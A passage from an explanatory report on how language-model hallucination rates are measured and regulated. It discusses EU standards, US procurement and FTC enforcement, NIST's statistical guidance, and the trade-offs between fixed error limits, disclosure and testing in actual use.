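Those requirements are late, as the Commission wanted the standards by August 31, 2025. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that a draft covering both accuracy and robustness was about to go to the Commission. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed parts of the same series on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy. The project for a separate accuracy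 part began on August 4, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from DIN, the German standards institute.

That leaves about 16 months before the first duties apply. This may be enough, since a related draft on quality management failed its vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but was published as a standard by July. However, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector, so that part seems unlikely to settle which judge or prompt a company should use for, say, patient summaries.

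A second document, ISO/IEC 23282, is more relevant because it covers how to evaluate language systems. DIN (2026) published a draft in September and took comments until November 4. The table compares the choices that affect a hallucination rate with the draft's contents list, as given in DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026).

| Choice | Headings in the draft |
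|---|---|
| Task | Separate clauses for question answering, summarization, translation and many others |
| Questions | A clause on requirements for test data |
| Judge | Automated metrics and human evaluation, but no heading on chat models as judges |
| Prompt | No heading on how to word the tested model's instructions |
| Definition of hallucination | No heading, though a clause on error criteria could include one |

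The draft therefore separates tasks, which matters a great deal, but its headings don't suggest a standard judge or prompt. Some of its metrics are also poor at finding hallucinations. For example, ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference reads "TechCorp's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations" and a model writes "beat" instead of "missed", eight of the nine words match and the summary scores 89%, although it reverses the main fact. The draft also includes newer metrics that compare meaning, and ETUC says it offers guidance on selecting and interpreting metrics, so a careful provider could avoid this problem.

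### Buying language models for US agencies

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* is a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, to federal agencies, dated December 11, 2025. It implements an executive order with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the truth-seeking principle, a language model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

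An agency that wants to buy a model must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and a summary card describing the model, system or data. Summary cards often include benchmark scores, but the memorandum doesn't require any particular score.

The agency can also ask for more information, including what the developer did to improve factuality and grounding, the system prompts with instructions for responding when information is incomplete, and benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Even for these requests, OMB names no benchmark and sets no minimum score or maximum error rate.

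A vendor can therefore choose a test on which its model does well. OpenAI could list GPT-6 Sol's hallucination rate on Vectara's summaries, and Google could list Gemini 4 Argon's on AA-Omniscience, each omitting the leaderboard where its model did worse than the other company's. Both cards would be truthful, but an agency comparing them would learn little about which model to buy. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

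OMB says agencies should make meeting the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But every current model sometimes gives false answers, and OMB's memorandum doesn't specify how many would violate the truth-seeking principle. An agency that wants a clear limit would have to write the limit and a test for it into its own contract.

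That flexibility is useful because agencies use language models for very different work. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for which truthfulness will probably matter more than political neutrality. Unless OMB extends it, the memorandum expires in December 2027, the same month the EU's first accuracy duties begin.

### Evidence for advertised accuracy

US consumer protection law requires a company that advertises an accuracy figure to have evidence for it, though it doesn't require companies to publish one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). Independent testing on general-purpose content found it 53% accurate,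 the National Law Review reported.

Much of the failure seems to be due to the kind of text the tool was given. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the developers had trained it almost entirely on academic writing, and it performed poorly on anything else. Similarly, GPT-5's low hallucination rate on short news stories on Vectara's leaderboard did not predict its rate on longer, more technical articles.

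The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims about its detection products without "competent and reliable evidence". What counts as such evidence for AI is still unsettled. In a note to clients, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell expects it to include information about how the company trained and tested the model.

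Workado was an easier case than most hallucination claims would be, because the gap in accuracy was very large and the testers could use texts whose origin they knew, which put most of the right answers beyond dispute. On 30 texts, a tool with 98% accuracy would make fewer than one mistake on average, and a tool with 53% accuracy would make about 14.

A case about hallucination could depend on the definition instead. Thomson Reuters measured its Westlaw tool at about 90% accuracy and Magesh and colleagues at 42%, a slightly wider gap than Workado's. But the two teams used different questions and may have graded citations differently, so the FTC would first have to establish what customers understood the claim to mean. The Texas settlement with Pieces addressed this problem by requiring the company to explain any metric it publishes.

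### NIST on benchmarks and uncertainty

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a voluntary guide that aims to make AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, NIST AI 800-2, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026. NIST says consistent practices for such evaluations are only beginning to emerge. For a hallucination benchmark, transparency would mean publishing at least the prompt, the judge and its version, the model's settings and the denominator of the reported rate.

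A companion report on uncertainty, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy", which is its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. The two may differ and need separate calculations, as ExecutiveGov explains.

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions many times and always gets the same 40 wrong. Its error rate on those questions is exactly 4%. But if the questions are a random sample of the work it will do, its error rate on that work has a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%. A company could truthfully report an error rate below 5% on the test without having shown that the rate will stay below 5% in use.

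NIST recommends considering a family of statistical models that estimate how hard each question is. A simple member of the family is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - d_i$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly, $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, which helps to separate the effect of the chosen questions from the randomness of repeated answers. NIST tried the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

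The method depends on choosing a suitable statistical model and doesn't correct for a biased judge, so hallucination rates still need to be checked against human labels.

### One model under a 5% limit

A legislature might prefer a simple rule, such as "the hallucination rate must be below 5%", but whether a model complied would depend on the test, as results for two models show.

| Model | Test | Hallucination rate | Below 5%? |
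|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Vectara, old articles, high effort | 1.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Vectara, old articles, minimal effort | 4.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Vectara, new articles | 15.1% | No |
| GPT-5 | HalluHard, no web search | 64.8% | No |
| GPT-5 | AA-Omniscience, original questions | 82.1% | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 4.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience, original questions | 15.1% | No |
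| Gemini 4 Argon | Vectara, new articles | 12.1% | No |

The same limit could also let through most models on one leaderboard and very few on another. Nearly 100 of the roughly 160 entries on Vectara's August 2025 board would have passed. On the AA-Omniscience board in early December 2026, only two entries would have passed, both Google models. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy on that board, would have failed by more than 50 points.

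A rule that set only a maximum hallucination rate would let a model pass by refusing to answer, so the rule would also need a minimum answer rate, such as Vectara's 95%.

The judge changes what the limit means. Applying the earlier correction for a judge's errors gives the true rate behind a measured rate of 5%:

| Hallucinations caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged | True rate at the 5% limit |
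|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 5% | 0% |

A model that hallucinates in 8% of its answers would tend to pass with the judge in the second row. Even a model that never hallucinates would have an expected score of 5% with the judge in the last row, and could pass only by chance.

The regulator must also decide how to treat sampling error. If a model passes whenever its measured rate on 200 answers is below 5%, a model with a true rate of 6% would pass about 23% of the time. Letting its vendor run the test five times with fresh questions and submit the best result would raise that chance to about 74%.

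A stricter regulator could require statistical evidence that the true rate is under the limit. For a limit *t* and a true rate *r*, an 80% chance of providing that evidence at the 5% significance level takes approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{t(1-t)}+0.84\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{t-r}\right)^2$$

answers. That is about 630 for a model with a true rate of 3% and about 2,700 for one with a true rate of 4%. The second model complies with the rule, but its vendor would need more than four times as many answers to prove it.

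### Fixed limits, disclosure and testing in use

A fixed limit is still appealing despite these problems. Every vendor would have to meet the same limit, a regulator could prove a violation without arguing over what "appropriate" means, and a small buyer wouldn't need a statistician. A carefully written rule could also avoid most of the reversals in the GPT-5 and Argon results by specifying the questions, prompt, judge, settings and denominator.

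A law that fixed all these details would need frequent amendments or would enforce an outdated test. AA-Omniscience had three graders in nine months, and both it and Vectara's leaderboard have replaced material that had become too easy. Developers could also train on the questions if they were public, while keeping them secret would make it hard for a vendor that failed to challenge the result.

Fixed limits are more practical for errors that a program can check, such as citations to court cases that don't exist. A limit of zero might even be reasonable for these. But that limit wouldn't cover errors like Lexis+ AI's citation of a real case that had overturned the rule it was cited to support.

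Disclosure, the approach of Article 15, suits many more tasks. It lets providers adopt better tests as they appear, and it can reveal that a low error rate came from easy questions or a lenient judge. But the vendor still chooses the test. Two vendors of recruitment tools could declare error rates of 2% and 10% because one counted only invented facts and the other also counted unsupported inferences. Many buyers wouldn't notice that the vendors had counted different things, and those who did couldn't convert one figure into the other.

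Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the counts behind each rate, the judge's agreement with human labels and the result under a second judge. But this information would only describe the product, so a poor product that was honestly described could stay on the market unless someone enforced the "appropriate level".

Tests are most useful to buyers when they are run in the setting where the system will be used. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2025) ran a pilot that tested generative AI applications instead of models alone. Its lessons included not expecting existing test data to be suitable, using language models as judges with skill and caution, and keeping human experts closely involved. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how NIST's ARIA programme also tests systems under varied real-world conditions and combines expert labels with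 feedback from human testers.

The main objection is that checking answers by hand takes a long time. At five minutes per answer, 630 answers take about 52 hours and 2,700 take about 225. A hospital could save time by combining automatic judges with a sample of human labels, as in the buyer's procedure described earlier, but it would still need staff who know the subject. Its results might not apply to another hospital with different records and prompts, and a regulator couldn't easily compare the two hospitals' results.

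For high-risk products, a regulator could combine these approaches by setting one test procedure and varying the error limit by use. The vendor would test its product on documents like the customer's, publish the method, have outside experts label a sample, and show that the top of the error range was below the limit for that use. This would be harder to manipulate than a single leaderboard score and easier to enforce than disclosure alone. It would also cost more than either, which may be acceptable for software that summarizes patient records but is hard to justify for a tool that drafts routine emails.
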